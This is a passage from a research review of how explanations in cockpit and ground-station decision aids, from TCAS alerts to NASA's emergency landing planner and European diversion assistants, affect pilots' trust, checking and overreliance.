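The alerts in this experiment were often unnecessary. In scenarios where the aircraft would have passed safely, the simple rule always triggered an alert, and the MIT rule triggered one in about half to nearly all cases, depending on how fast the intruder converged. Pritchett and Hansman saw a trend toward the displays helping people reject these false alarms, but little that was statistically significant.

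Pritchett's larger follow-up, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, gave clearer results on timing. In it, 45 people completed 45 runs each. With MIT alerts, their reactions came closest to the MIT rule when the map showed the matching boundary. They were farthest from it when the map showed the simple distance boundary, which was familiar but contradicted the alert.

Participants still took about five seconds on average to react after an alert, which is all the time TCAS allows a pilot. This included time to deliberate, because Pritchett had asked them for their best judgement. She also points out that they tended to react after both rules had triggered, so the MIT boundary may simply have made them react earlier, which was safer whether or not they had adopted its logic.

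### Compliance with real commands

The most detailed official figures on real flights come from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management across Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They found them in 12 months of radar recordings, made in 2020 or earlier and covering more than nine million flight hours. They scored the responses in two ways, with very different results:

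| Response after eight seconds | Strict test | Test allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not a category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict test uses only the aircraft's vertical speed. If an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gets a command to level off and is still climbing eight seconds later, it is counted as moving the opposite way, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. The fairer test allows five seconds for the pilot to react and a quarter of g for the manoeuvre. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cited the 34% as a sign of an alarming trend, but nearly all of it disappears under the fairer test. The airlines' association IATA planned to add measures based on the fairer test to its safety dashboard in 2025.

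Even on the fairer test, almost half of the pilots' responses were wrong in some way, and pilots did worst on the most urgent commands. They correctly followed only 31% of commands to climb or descend, compared with 63% of commands to level off. In the few close encounters where the outcome could be measured, aircraft passed farther apart when the pilot followed a climb or descend command. For climbs, the average vertical gap was 625 feet when the pilot followed the command and 297 feet when the pilot did not respond, but the first figure comes from only two pilots.

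We don't know how much of this is second-guessing, because radar can't show why a pilot did something and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons. A weak response could easily be poor technique or surprise. The 10% or so who did nothing or went the wrong way are more likely to have refused deliberately, although some of them may have been confused.

Pilots' accounts suggest that some second-guess resolution advisories. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15% of their advisories. The main reason, given for 45% of these, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft can't be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to spot it in time.

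Seeing the other aircraft is also a poor reason to disobey a command. *Loss of Separation* describes a Finnair crew that kept descending after a command to climb, with the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had obeyed a command to descend, which TCAS then had to reverse to a climb. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association IFALPA says the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the display.

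### Quick compliance or second-guessing

Pritchett and Hansman prefer to show pilots the quantity that the system calculates and the threshold it uses, so that a pilot who insists on checking a command can do so quickly and will usually agree with it. Another way to get more obedience would be to make commands mandatory and remove any information that encourages pilots to do something else, but they doubt this would work well. Pilots could no longer correct a system that had failed, and crews would still get information from the window and the radio.

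Their own results can support either policy. The third experiment and its follow-up suggest that people agree with an alert more when they see the reason for it, while the first suggests that a richer display gives them the confidence to overrule it. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the enhanced map added evidence that fitted the pilots' own distance rule, whereas the matching boundary showed the rule behind the alert.

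But the evidence for second-guessing comes from airline pilots who were flying manoeuvres and were supposed to obey, while the evidence for quick compliance comes largely from people who pressed a button and were allowed to disagree. The latter also concerns when to act, rather than whether to climb or descend. None of these experiments gave airline crews a TCAS command together with a matching reason, so quick compliance remains a reasonable hope with some laboratory support.

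The trade-off also differs from the icing example, where the command displays were wrong 30% of the time. When the system is reliable and only seconds remain, the strongest argument for an explanation is that it could keep pilots from refusing correct commands. Suppose that 1% of collision commands are wrong, and that an explanation raises the share of wrong commands that pilots refuse from 20% to 60%. Pilots would then catch four more wrong commands in every thousand commands issued. If wrongly refusing a command does as much harm as wrongly obeying one, refusing four more correct commands per thousand would cancel that gain. But an explanation that cut refusals of correct commands from 10% to 8% would prevent about 20 wrong refusals per thousand, five times the gain from catching errors, even if it didn't help pilots catch any wrong commands.

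The displayed reason must be simple enough to take in at a glance. Pritchett and Hansman worried that the MIT boundary, which kept changing shape, would be too distracting on a display that pilots scan throughout the final approach. More capable alerting rules tend to be harder to draw. They argue that if a rule becomes too complex to show, pilots may not follow its alerts, which would limit the usefulness of the alerting system as well as the display.

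## NASA's emergency landing planner: trust under rising levels of explanation

A traffic map can show a simple alerting rule, but NASA's planner for emergency diversions weighs too many factors for any map to show the whole calculation. Its designers instead summarised the calculation as a percentage and a few sentences. In two experiments, researchers working for NASA and the US Air Force varied how much of this summary pilots saw. Pilots trusted the planner more when they saw more of the summary, and in the second experiment they also checked its advice less.

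### What the planner computes

The Emergency Landing Planner began as a cockpit aid for aircraft with damage or failed controls. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes how the planner looks for a route to every runway within range, which can mean hundreds of airports at high altitude. The planner places 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace and connects each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives 100,000 possible legs. It estimates each leg's chance of success, given the weather and what the aircraft can still do. One search joins the legs into the safest routes, and a second, finer search shortens and smooths them. The crew gets a ranked list of runways in under six seconds and can ask for a new list as conditions change.

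The planner ranks runways by expected loss of life, including people on the ground. *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015) lists what goes into the risk estimate for each phase of the flight. En route risk depends on how well the aircraft handles, how long and complicated the route is, and the weather along it. Approach risk depends on the cloud ceiling, the visibility, the type of instrument approach and the number of people living under the path. Runway risk covers length, width, wind and landing speed. Airport risk depends on the emergency services at or near the site.

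In 2010 Meuleau and colleagues had five airline crews fly a full-motion simulator with the planner and with a plain list of nearby airports sorted by runway length. In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference. In bad weather crews generally decided faster with the planner, and in a few very hard cases they took four to five minutes to decide with it and more than 20 with the list.

Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the planner ranked low, despite blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and nearly all of those attempts ended in a fatal crash. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a headwind, and the crews who chose it generally landed safely. If the crews who chose Colorado Springs could see the ranking, their choice was a case of underreliance on the planner. The cockpit display only had room to explain rankings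 with two-letter codes, such as "RL" for a runway length problem.

Meuleau and colleagues also concluded from the same test that the planner underestimated the danger of crosswinds to an aircraft with a damaged rudder and gave too little weight to touchdown speed. It ignored rough terrain near the approach path, which the pilots did consider. A pilot who disagreed with the planner could therefore be right, so a good explanation would have to help whether the pilot or the planner was right.

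NASA later moved the planner to a ground station as part of its research on single-pilot airliners, in which an operator on the ground would help the pilot in an emergency. Dao and colleagues collected questionnaires from 35 airline pilots who had played that operator. In 27% of trials, the pilots apparently did not understand why the planner had ranked its top recommendation first. One commented, "No clue why the recommendations were picked." The scenarios required the pilots to end up with the top recommendation whatever they thought of it, so their acceptance is not evidence that they trusted it, but the complaint gave NASA a reason to add explanations.

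### Three levels of explanation

Both experiments used the same three levels of explanation. In terms of the three-level transparency model, the second level of explanation added the "what next" to the first, and the third added the "why" to the second.

| Level | What it added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Airport, runway, runway length, type of approach and distance | "COS 35L" (Colorado Springs, runway 35 left) |
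| Percentage | The chance of landing on the first attempt | "a 55% chance that you will be able to successfully complete the approach" |
| Percentage and reasons | A short statement about each phase of the flight | "The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing" |

Pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts at every level of explanation, so the experiments varied the explanation but not the pilots' access to that information.

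The percentage is easy to misread. A 55% chance of success means a 45% chance of having to break off the landing and try again, not a 45% chance of crashing.

### Pilots with information the planner lacked

Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, gave 12 commercial pilots six diversion scenarios around Denver, two at each level of explanation. The pilots worked through slides at a desk and thought aloud. For each scenario, they rated the safety of five possible landings, shown in random order, and ranked them from best to worst. They had no time limit, so the study can show whether an explanation changes a pilot's judgement, but not what drawbacks it has under time pressure.

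Trust scores rose with each level of explanation, though only the difference between no explanation and full reasons was statistically significant. Agreement between the pilots' safety ratings and the planner's followed the same pattern. Even with full reasons, agreement was fairly poor, partly because pilots judged a landing by whether they could fly it themselves. They were also less cautious than the planner. Their confidence in their own choices was high and did not change between levels.

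The explanations had no significant effect on workload. Workload ratings were lowest when pilots had the percentage alone, and Ho and colleagues suspect that pilots relied on the number and put less effort into examining the rest. All 12 pilots still preferred to have the reasons. One said that the display "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed", but the study did not count how often this happened.

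The most informative scenarios in the study are the half in which the planner lacked an important fact. In one, a passenger on a flight out of Denver had a medical emergency; in another, a windshield had shattered; and in the third, the cabin had lost pressure. The planner used no data on passengers, hospitals or repair facilities, and the pilots' training manual warned them of this. The pilots could see ratings of each airport's facilities on the same page as the weather. A pilot with well-calibrated trust should have agreed with the planner in the ordinary scenarios and disagreed with it in these.

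Ho and colleagues correlated each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a "subject matter expert" ranking, which they made by pooling the answers of the 12 participants, not by asking a separate panel. The second correlation therefore measures how far a pilot agreed with the group. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

| Pilots' ranking compared with | No explanation | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
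|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner, pilots had extra information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pooled pilots, same information | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Pooled pilots, extra information | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Pilots used information that the planner lacked. Their average correlation with the planner was 0.67 when both had the same information and 0.26 when the pilots had more, a statistically significant difference.

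Showing the percentage alone seems to have produced the better pattern of trust. Agreement with the planner rose where it had the relevant facts and stayed low where it did not. Adding the reasons brought no further gain in the ordinary scenarios. Where the planner lacked relevant facts, the reasons led pilots to agree more with its ranking and less with one another's. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too convincing and led to over-trust. This is plausible, since a pilot reading three sound statements about the route, the approach and the runway could easily forget that none of them concerned the sick passenger.

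None of these shifts between levels was statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for them, including that the scenarios differed too much from one another and that pilots disagreed about how much weight to give a hospital or a repair shop.

Rank correlation is also a poor measure of overreliance, because it depends on the whole list, while only the first choice decides where the aircraft lands. Suppose the planner ranks five airports in the order A, B, C, D, E, but only B is near a suitable hospital. A pilot who ranks them B, A, C, D, E has corrected the mistake, yet this ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the planner's. The correlation drops to 0 for a pilot who answers A, E, D, C, B, even though this pilot would follow the planner to the wrong airport. The rise from 0.16 to 0.42 is a reason to look for overreliance, but the share of pilots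 who put the planner's first choice first would have been a much better test of it.

### Six aircraft at once

The second experiment was more realistic. Sadler and colleagues had 12 airline pilots play the ground operator at a simulated station. The pilots used the planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which included the same risk calculation. Each pilot worked through six scenarios and had to find a landing site for each of six aircraft per scenario. For three of the aircraft, the best available runway offered an 80–100% chance of landing on the first attempt. For the other three, the best chance was 40–65%.

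Trust was again highest with full reasons and lowest with no explanation. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the same experiment, although it gives the number of pilots as 13, so the two papers should count as one result. The test statistic for trust is identical in both, and Sadler and colleagues describe the Lyons paper as a separate examination of their data. The Lyons paper also says two-thirds of the participants were captains, which is possible with 12 people but not with 13.

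Lyons and colleagues found that pilots gave the bare recommendation lower trust scores when they had already used a version with more explanation. Part of the difference in trust between the three levels may therefore come from annoyance at losing a feature, which operators who had only ever used one version would not feel.

Sadler and colleagues also logged whether pilots verified a recommendation, by looking at the weather broadcast or approach chart behind it, and whether they explored alternatives, by asking about any other airport.

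| Pilot's action | No explanation | Percentage, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, low-risk aircraft | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Verified, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The fall in verification was statistically significant, and the stated percentage chance of success seems to have caused it. Pilots who also had the planner's reasons verified and explored about as often as those who had only the percentage, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no part in the decision to check. Trust scores were highest when pilots had the reasons, but there was no matching change in how they checked.

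Pilots' checking fell just as far when they saw only a percentage as when they saw reasons on screen. Reading the reasons may have replaced some checks, since a pilot who has just read that the crosswind is too strong has less need to open the weather report. But that can't explain the drop with the percentage alone, which contains no facts about the weather.

The paper's abstract reports that pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations in every condition, which left little room for an increase. They accepted significantly fewer for high-risk aircraft. Only two of the 12 pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation with full reasons, compared with five with no explanation. Full reasons did not lead every pilot to accept the advice uncritically, although with so few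 pilots the difference could be due to chance.

Sadler and colleagues describe the scenarios, in which six aircraft needed somewhere to land, as time-pressured. They report no decision times, although the system recorded the time of every action, so we don't know how short of time the pilots were or how many seconds they saved by checking less.

### Saved effort or lost vigilance

Sadler and colleagues treat the rise in trust and the fall in checking as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on automation, and there is a good case for this. Pilots with no explanation explored alternatives about equally often for safe and risky diversions, because they had no quick way to tell them apart. Pilots who saw the percentage explored half as often for the low-risk aircraft and just as often for the high-risk ones. An operator with six aircraft can't investigate everything, and the display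 helped these pilots focus on the more dangerous cases. The earlier simulator crashes at Colorado Springs also show that a pilot's own preference can be much worse than the planner's ranking, so getting pilots to take good advice is valuable.

But the pilots used the planner's own estimate of risk to decide where to direct their effort, which works only if that estimate is right. If an old wind report inflated the percentage, as in the earlier diversion example, the recommendation would be among those pilots verified least. Asking the planner to evaluate other airports would offer limited protection, because those estimates would come from the same system. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the recommended runway was always the best by the planner's own calculation.

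For low-risk aircraft, verification fell from about 62% to about 31%. If checking always exposes an error, and pilots check wrong recommendations as often as right ones, the share of wrong recommendations they miss would rise from about 38% to about 69%.

| Planner's error rate (invented) | Checks skipped for each extra error missed | Time saved, at 15 seconds a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 25 minutes |
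| 5% | 20 | 5 minutes |

With a very reliable planner, the 25 minutes of an operator's attention saved for each missed error might well prevent more harm than the error would cause, if several emergencies are happening at once. Saving only five minutes per missed error seems too little when the error could put an airliner on the wrong runway. These assumptions are crude, because a pilot might suspect a wrong recommendation for other reasons and be more likely to check it. Neither experiment measured the planner's error rate in service.

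Of the two studies, only the 2014 one included cases where the planner was effectively wrong. Its results in those cases lean slightly against the optimistic reading, at least for the reasons. But the cases tested a blind spot that the experimenters had pointed out in advance, and an unexpected fault in the data would presumably be harder to catch.

Designers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off by making checks quicker. Pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study complained most often about the number of menus they had to open to find the weather and the charts. Another version of the ground station displayed the destination's weather broadcast alongside the recommendation. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues quote an operator who liked this because "you don't just blindly trust, you can verify". During a busy shift, operators are much more likely to make a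 check that takes one glance than one that requires opening three menus.

### Adjusting the planner's priorities

NASA next let operators change how the planner weighed its options. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots each run two 50-minute sessions at the ground station. They monitored up to 30 aircraft and handled about six diversions per session. In one session they had a set of "teaming" tools, which included a table comparing the recommended airports on risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. Sliders above the table showed how much weight the planner gave each factor, and the operator could move them and request new recommendations. An electronic checklist replaced the paper one.

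This version of the planner could deal with the sick passenger. In one medical emergency example, it ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer to the aircraft, because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who saw this in the table could understand the choice at once, or decide that arrival time mattered more and change the weights. The designers had also replaced the planner's numerical output with verbal descriptions because pilots had found the numbers misleading, according to slides on the trial by Brandt, Russell and colleagues. This complicates the earlier result, in which a number alone apparently cut checking by a third or more.

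All six operators preferred the teaming tools. They were significantly more confident in their own diversion choices with the tools (7.8 on a nine-point scale) than without them (6.3). They did not become significantly more willing to follow the planner without hesitation, and they were reluctant to let it decide for them.

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues timed the operators and used cameras to record where they looked. The earlier experiments produced no timing data.

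| Average per flight-plan change | With teaming tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Looking at other displays | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

The tools made each change take almost 60% longer, yet the operators rated their workload as lower. Workload ratings alone would not have shown the delay. The extra 37 seconds is probably acceptable when a flight has half an hour of fuel to spare, but it could matter a lot with a fire on board.

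Strybel and colleagues had suggested that time spent on the other displays might indicate how much operators were verifying the recommendations. Operators spent less time on those displays when they had the tools, which fits the drop in verification in the earlier experiment, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Viewing time is also a weaker sign of verification here, because the tools put more of the relevant facts on the planner's own display.

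The operators used the explanation to challenge the planner in at least one kind of emergency. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six changed the weight given to distance. Only two adjusted the weights when the weather was bad at the destination, and one did so for a medical emergency. Changing the weights let operators correct the planner's priorities without rejecting its advice outright. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the additional time led to better decisions, but they had no measure of decision quality, so it is unknown whether the corrected diversions were better.

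The trial also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the sliders and the checklist. It is unclear whether the comparison session included the planner's reasons. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a window that showed them in both sessions, while Strybel and colleagues list them as missing from the session without the tools.

NASA then put the tools on a tablet in a flight simulator, where 12 airline pilots used them to handle emergencies from the cockpit. These pilots also preferred the tools, but Battiste and colleagues report no difference in their ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust.

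## Airline diversions: recommendations compared with continuous support

NASA's planner made its recommendation after an emergency began, but airline crews start preparing for a possible diversion much earlier. Researchers in Munich built an aid that supports this preparation by pointing out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. They compared it with one that recommends an airport only when something goes wrong.

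### How a crew chooses an airport

Many European airlines teach crews to make difficult decisions with FORDEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen in the common spelling FOR-DEC marks a pause for thought before the decision. If a passenger falls ill, crews first find out how serious the illness is and how much fuel remains. They list the airports within reach and compare the weather, runways and hospitals. After the pause, they choose one, fly there and keep checking whether the choice still makes sense.

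Collecting the facts is the most laborious part, because weather reports, charts and the aircraft's status come from separate systems. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* (Niermann, Küls and colleagues, 2025) cites a German simulator study in which the whole process took up to 20 minutes. An airliner cruising at 450 knots flies 150 nautical miles in that time, so the airport that was best at the start may be far behind it by the end.

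For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots about how they handle diversions. The pilots carry extra fuel if the forecast is bad, always have a backup plan and keep track of the airports they pass. When time is very short, they mostly check whether the first available airport is suitable, and compare several only if they have more time.

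A recommendation that appears after the emergency begins gives the crew a decision before they have worked through the facts, options and risks. They then have to reason backward from the recommended airport, looking for anything wrong with it. In forward reasoning, the crew works from the facts to a decision, and an aid can help by making the facts easier to find. The difference matters most when the aid lacks an important fact, as NASA's early planner did in the case of the sick passenger, because a crew reasoning backward tends to check only the factors on the screen.

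### Neither blind trust nor constant checking

Zhang and colleagues showed the eight pilots two mock-ups. One ranked the airports by criteria the pilot could set. The other kept a table of airports on screen throughout the flight and marked information that needed attention, such as a storm on the route, but recommended nothing. The interviewers then asked what the pilots would do if the airport that looked best lay in a new no-fly zone that was missing from the aid's data.

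Seven of the eight pilots said they would use an aid only if they could rely on it, and did not want to wonder during an emergency whether it was correct. One asked, "Do I have to do that every single time?" Another said that an aid he had to question would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make up their own minds before consulting it. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same tension in what seem to be the first three of these interviews, describing it as a demand for "guaranteed trustworthiness", which nobody can supply for a decision with so many possible complications.

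Zhang and colleagues try to resolve the contradiction with the idea of appropriation, a term they take from the design researcher Alan Dix. It means that users adapt a tool to their own purposes, including ones its designers did not foresee. On this view, the pilots accept that the aid will miss things, but they don't want to spend an emergency mainly judging whether it is right. They want information they can use to make their own decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest making that easier by showing what the information is based on, letting pilots steer the aid, and having it support them throughout the flight so that they already know it when they need it.

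Appropriation is a good answer to when pilots should check the aid, because it moves some of the work of trust calibration to a calmer time. A pilot who has compared the aid's table with the weather during a quiet hour of cruise has less to check in an emergency. But someone still has to notice a wrong figure, and the mock-up that offered continuous support listed about 20 items for each of seven airports.

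The interviews are also weak evidence about which aid would work better, because the pilots only watched demonstrations. After three interviews, Storath and colleagues thought pilots preferred the unobtrusive version. By the end, five of the eight preferred the version with rankings, mainly because the rankings were less cluttered and made good options easier to spot, and two preferred the version with hints. Five said they would like a combination.

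The pilots did agree that they wanted to know where the aid's information came from and how old it was. None asked how the algorithm worked. In the earlier example of an outdated wind report, showing the time of the report would have exposed the error faster than any account of how the aid weighed the wind. One pilot also mentioned that a screenshot from a certified aid could help defend a decision in court, which would give pilots a reason to follow the aid when in doubt.

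### Four versions of one aid

*Beyond Recommendations* reports the experiment that followed. Zhang, Feger and colleagues had 32 professional pilots, nearly all of them first officers, fly an Airbus A320 simulation on a desktop computer with a tablet beside it. Each pilot flew alone, thought aloud and used one of four versions of the aid, with eight pilots per version.

| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency |
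|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of nearby airports |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table, sorted by the aid's score, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted | The same, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
| Combined | As for continuous support | As for recommendations |

The aid scored each airport with a weighted sum of criteria. Its explanation was the list of criteria, shown above the table's columns, and yellow or red highlights where an airport barely met or failed one. Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria and see the ranking change. The experimenters told all the pilots that the aid used no information outside the table.

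Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the aid favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, as did 30 of the 32 pilots.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid favoured Casablanca. The experimenters expected pilots to dislike this option because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including all but one of those with no recommendation or highlights. The scenario therefore could not show whether the aid misled anyone.

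### The trap at Hanover

In the third scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The aid favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no data on traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which had filled up in the real event behind the scenario. If a pilot asked air traffic control about traffic or raised it as a concern, the experimenters replied that Hanover was running out of space. They counted a pilot as overreliant for choosing Hanover without considering traffic at all.

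| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone fell into the trap significantly more often than the baseline group (one-sided p = 0.02). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the baseline. These results do not establish that continuous support protects pilots from bad recommendations, because that claim depends on comparing the combined version with recommendations alone. Pilots made three errors with the combined version and six with recommendations alone, a difference that could easily be luck (p is about 0.16 on the same test).

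The third column of the table also slightly weakens the main result. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, without mentioning traffic. If the measure is how many pilots noticed the traffic problem, the count is five in the baseline group and two in the recommendations group, which is not a statistically significant difference with groups of eight. This count may be unfair to the baseline group, because those two pilots might have thought of the traffic if they had seriously considered Hanover.

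The think-aloud records support the explanation based on forward reasoning. Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the recommendations and worked out options for themselves, including the two who thought of the traffic. But more careful pilots may be more likely both to ignore recommendations and to think of the traffic.

Half of the pilots with continuous support also chose Hanover, although their version made no recommendation, and the highlights seem to be partly responsible. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Baseline pilots, who saw the same runway condition without the colour, ignored it or dismissed it with a brief comment. Many pilots with highlights also judged the wet runways harmless but found the red hard to disregard, and one said it had drawn him towards Hanover. An explanation can therefore influence a decision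 even when the pilot disagrees with it.

The pilots had plenty of time to think in this scenario, so time pressure can't explain why they overlooked the traffic. The two more urgent scenarios contained no clearly bad recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuous support helps pilots catch errors when time is short.

### Seconds saved and seconds moved

After the engine failure, all three versions with highlights or recommendations led to faster decisions than the baseline. The average saving was 85 seconds with recommendations alone, 99 with continuous support alone and 119 with both. The saving with recommendations alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the three versions did not differ significantly from one another.

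The heart attack was the most urgent case. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only one kind of support. *Beyond Recommendations* reports the 82-second difference as significant, but only by a looser standard than usual (p = 0.07). In the Hamburg scenario, none of the versions differed significantly.

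The pilots' thinking aloud again suggests a reason. Many pilots with the combined version had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent diversion. Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm their plan, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone. Most of the other pilots with recommendations alone first had to check an airport they hadn't prepared for. In the engine scenario, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine before turning to the diversion. By then the aircraft had moved, and much of their preparation was out of date.

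The experimenters started the clock when the pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support had already spent up to a couple of minutes with the table, so they had done some of the work before timing began. This is usually worthwhile, since a minute matters much less in cruise than in an emergency. But diversions are rare. Niermann and colleagues quote a rate of 0.2–0.3% of flights, or one in every 330 to 500. If crews spent an extra five minutes per flight with the table, they would spend 28 to 42 hours on it for each diversion. Crews look for possible landing sites anyway, so the extra time may be small, but the experimenters did not measure it. They also did not measure workload or where the pilots looked.

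Pilots may also decide quickly because they have stopped comparing options. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), Hentati, Letouze and colleagues walked six airline pilots through mock-ups of a rerouting assistant. The pilots decided faster when it offered one route than when it offered two or three. Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted the single route simply because it was there. The pilots rated the three-route version most useful.

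### What pilots asked of the reasons

Thirty of the 32 pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* named the quick overview of information as the aid's main benefit, which even the baseline version provided. Seventeen favoured recommendations and 11 opposed them. All the pilots accepted highlights in principle, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

Only three pilots wondered why the aid had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the time to an airport covered the approach or whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. A list of the factors behind a recommendation wouldn't answer these questions, which are about whether the aid is solving the same problem as the pilot.

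Some pilots used the editable criteria to challenge the aid's recommendations. They relaxed a limit they thought unimportant and checked whether their favourite airport moved up the list. If it did, most took this as confirmation of their choice, which is risky because almost any airport will rise if the pilot removes enough of the criteria against it. The tool worked as it should for one pilot, who reconsidered his choice when he could not get the aid to recommend it.

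### The German Aerospace Centre's assistants

The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) is developing several assistants that still make recommendations but add much of what these pilots asked for. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) reports that pilots worried early on that interpreting an AI system's results would take too much mental effort. The designers decided to show selected parts of the calculation, which pilots could interpret with their own knowledge, and to leave out the algorithm.

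Seven airline pilots tried the resulting aid in a simulator with five emergencies. They generally understood the information, but some misread the small green and red arrows. The arrows showed how heavily the aid weighted a factor, but some pilots thought they forecast whether the factor would rise or fall. Some took red to mean that a value was outside the aircraft's limits, while others thought it meant only that the aid rated the value as bad. In an emergency, this confusion might lead a pilot to reject a usable runway. The pilots also asked the designers to show what backup plan they would still have at the chosen airport and how much fuel they would have on arrival.

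The airport assistant described by Niermann and colleagues runs in the background throughout the flight and always shows three ranked airports. The crew can switch it to a medical, technical or "land as soon as possible" mode, which reweights its criteria. A ring around each airport fills up according to its score, so the crew can see how far apart the airports are in the ranking. Pilots can check the source and age of any item. They can also replace the third airport with one of their own and see why it scores lower, so a crew reasoning forward can quickly test its plan.

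Niermann and colleagues expect crews to gain trust by seeing that the aid agrees with them on ordinary flights. This would make the aid familiar, but it is a poor test of reliability, because even a mediocre aid would pick sensible airports on a clear day for an aircraft with no faults. Crews might then also trust it during a hydraulic failure in bad weather. Unlike the Munich version, the aid shows its ranking even in quiet flight, so crews may see its answer before forming their own. Niermann and colleagues report that the aid significantly reduces pilots' mental load but give no measurements.

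DLR showed another prototype to 14 pilots online, and Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz reported the results in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*. Thirteen pilots wanted filters that better reflected their airline's needs, and their suggestions included maintenance, medical care and a second independent runway. Twelve wanted to see the planned route on the map. The least popular feature was a set of coloured bars comparing airports, which most pilots found complex and thought would take practice to read. Paul and colleagues chose non-urgent failures because they expected pilots with an urgent one to take the nearest suitable airport without using the aid much.

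Making the model easier to read may also reduce its accuracy. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, trained three models to predict which of three airports pilots would prefer. A model built from simple if–then rules with fixed thresholds matched pilots' preferences 78% of the time, a neural network 82%, and a model with more flexible but less readable rules 86%. These figures don't measure the safety of the landing. The 7,140 training and test cases were also variations on only 12 survey scenarios, so the models could perform much worse in an emergency unlike those scenarios. The rules were not tested with pilots as explanations.

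### Language models in recreated accidents

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can answer a pilot's questions in ordinary sentences. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents a tool that connects a language model to a flight simulator and can suggest an airport based on the failure and the weather. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) uses a virtual-reality preflight task to test guidance that adapts to a pilot's mental state.

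Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study* (2025), tested such a model during a dangerous take-off. They randomly gave one of two assistants to each of 23 volunteers, who were mostly less experienced than airline crews. The control group could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model with access to the aircraft's manuals, by voice or text. The other group had LISA, the researchers' own alerting system, which used rules and machine learning to compare the state of the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

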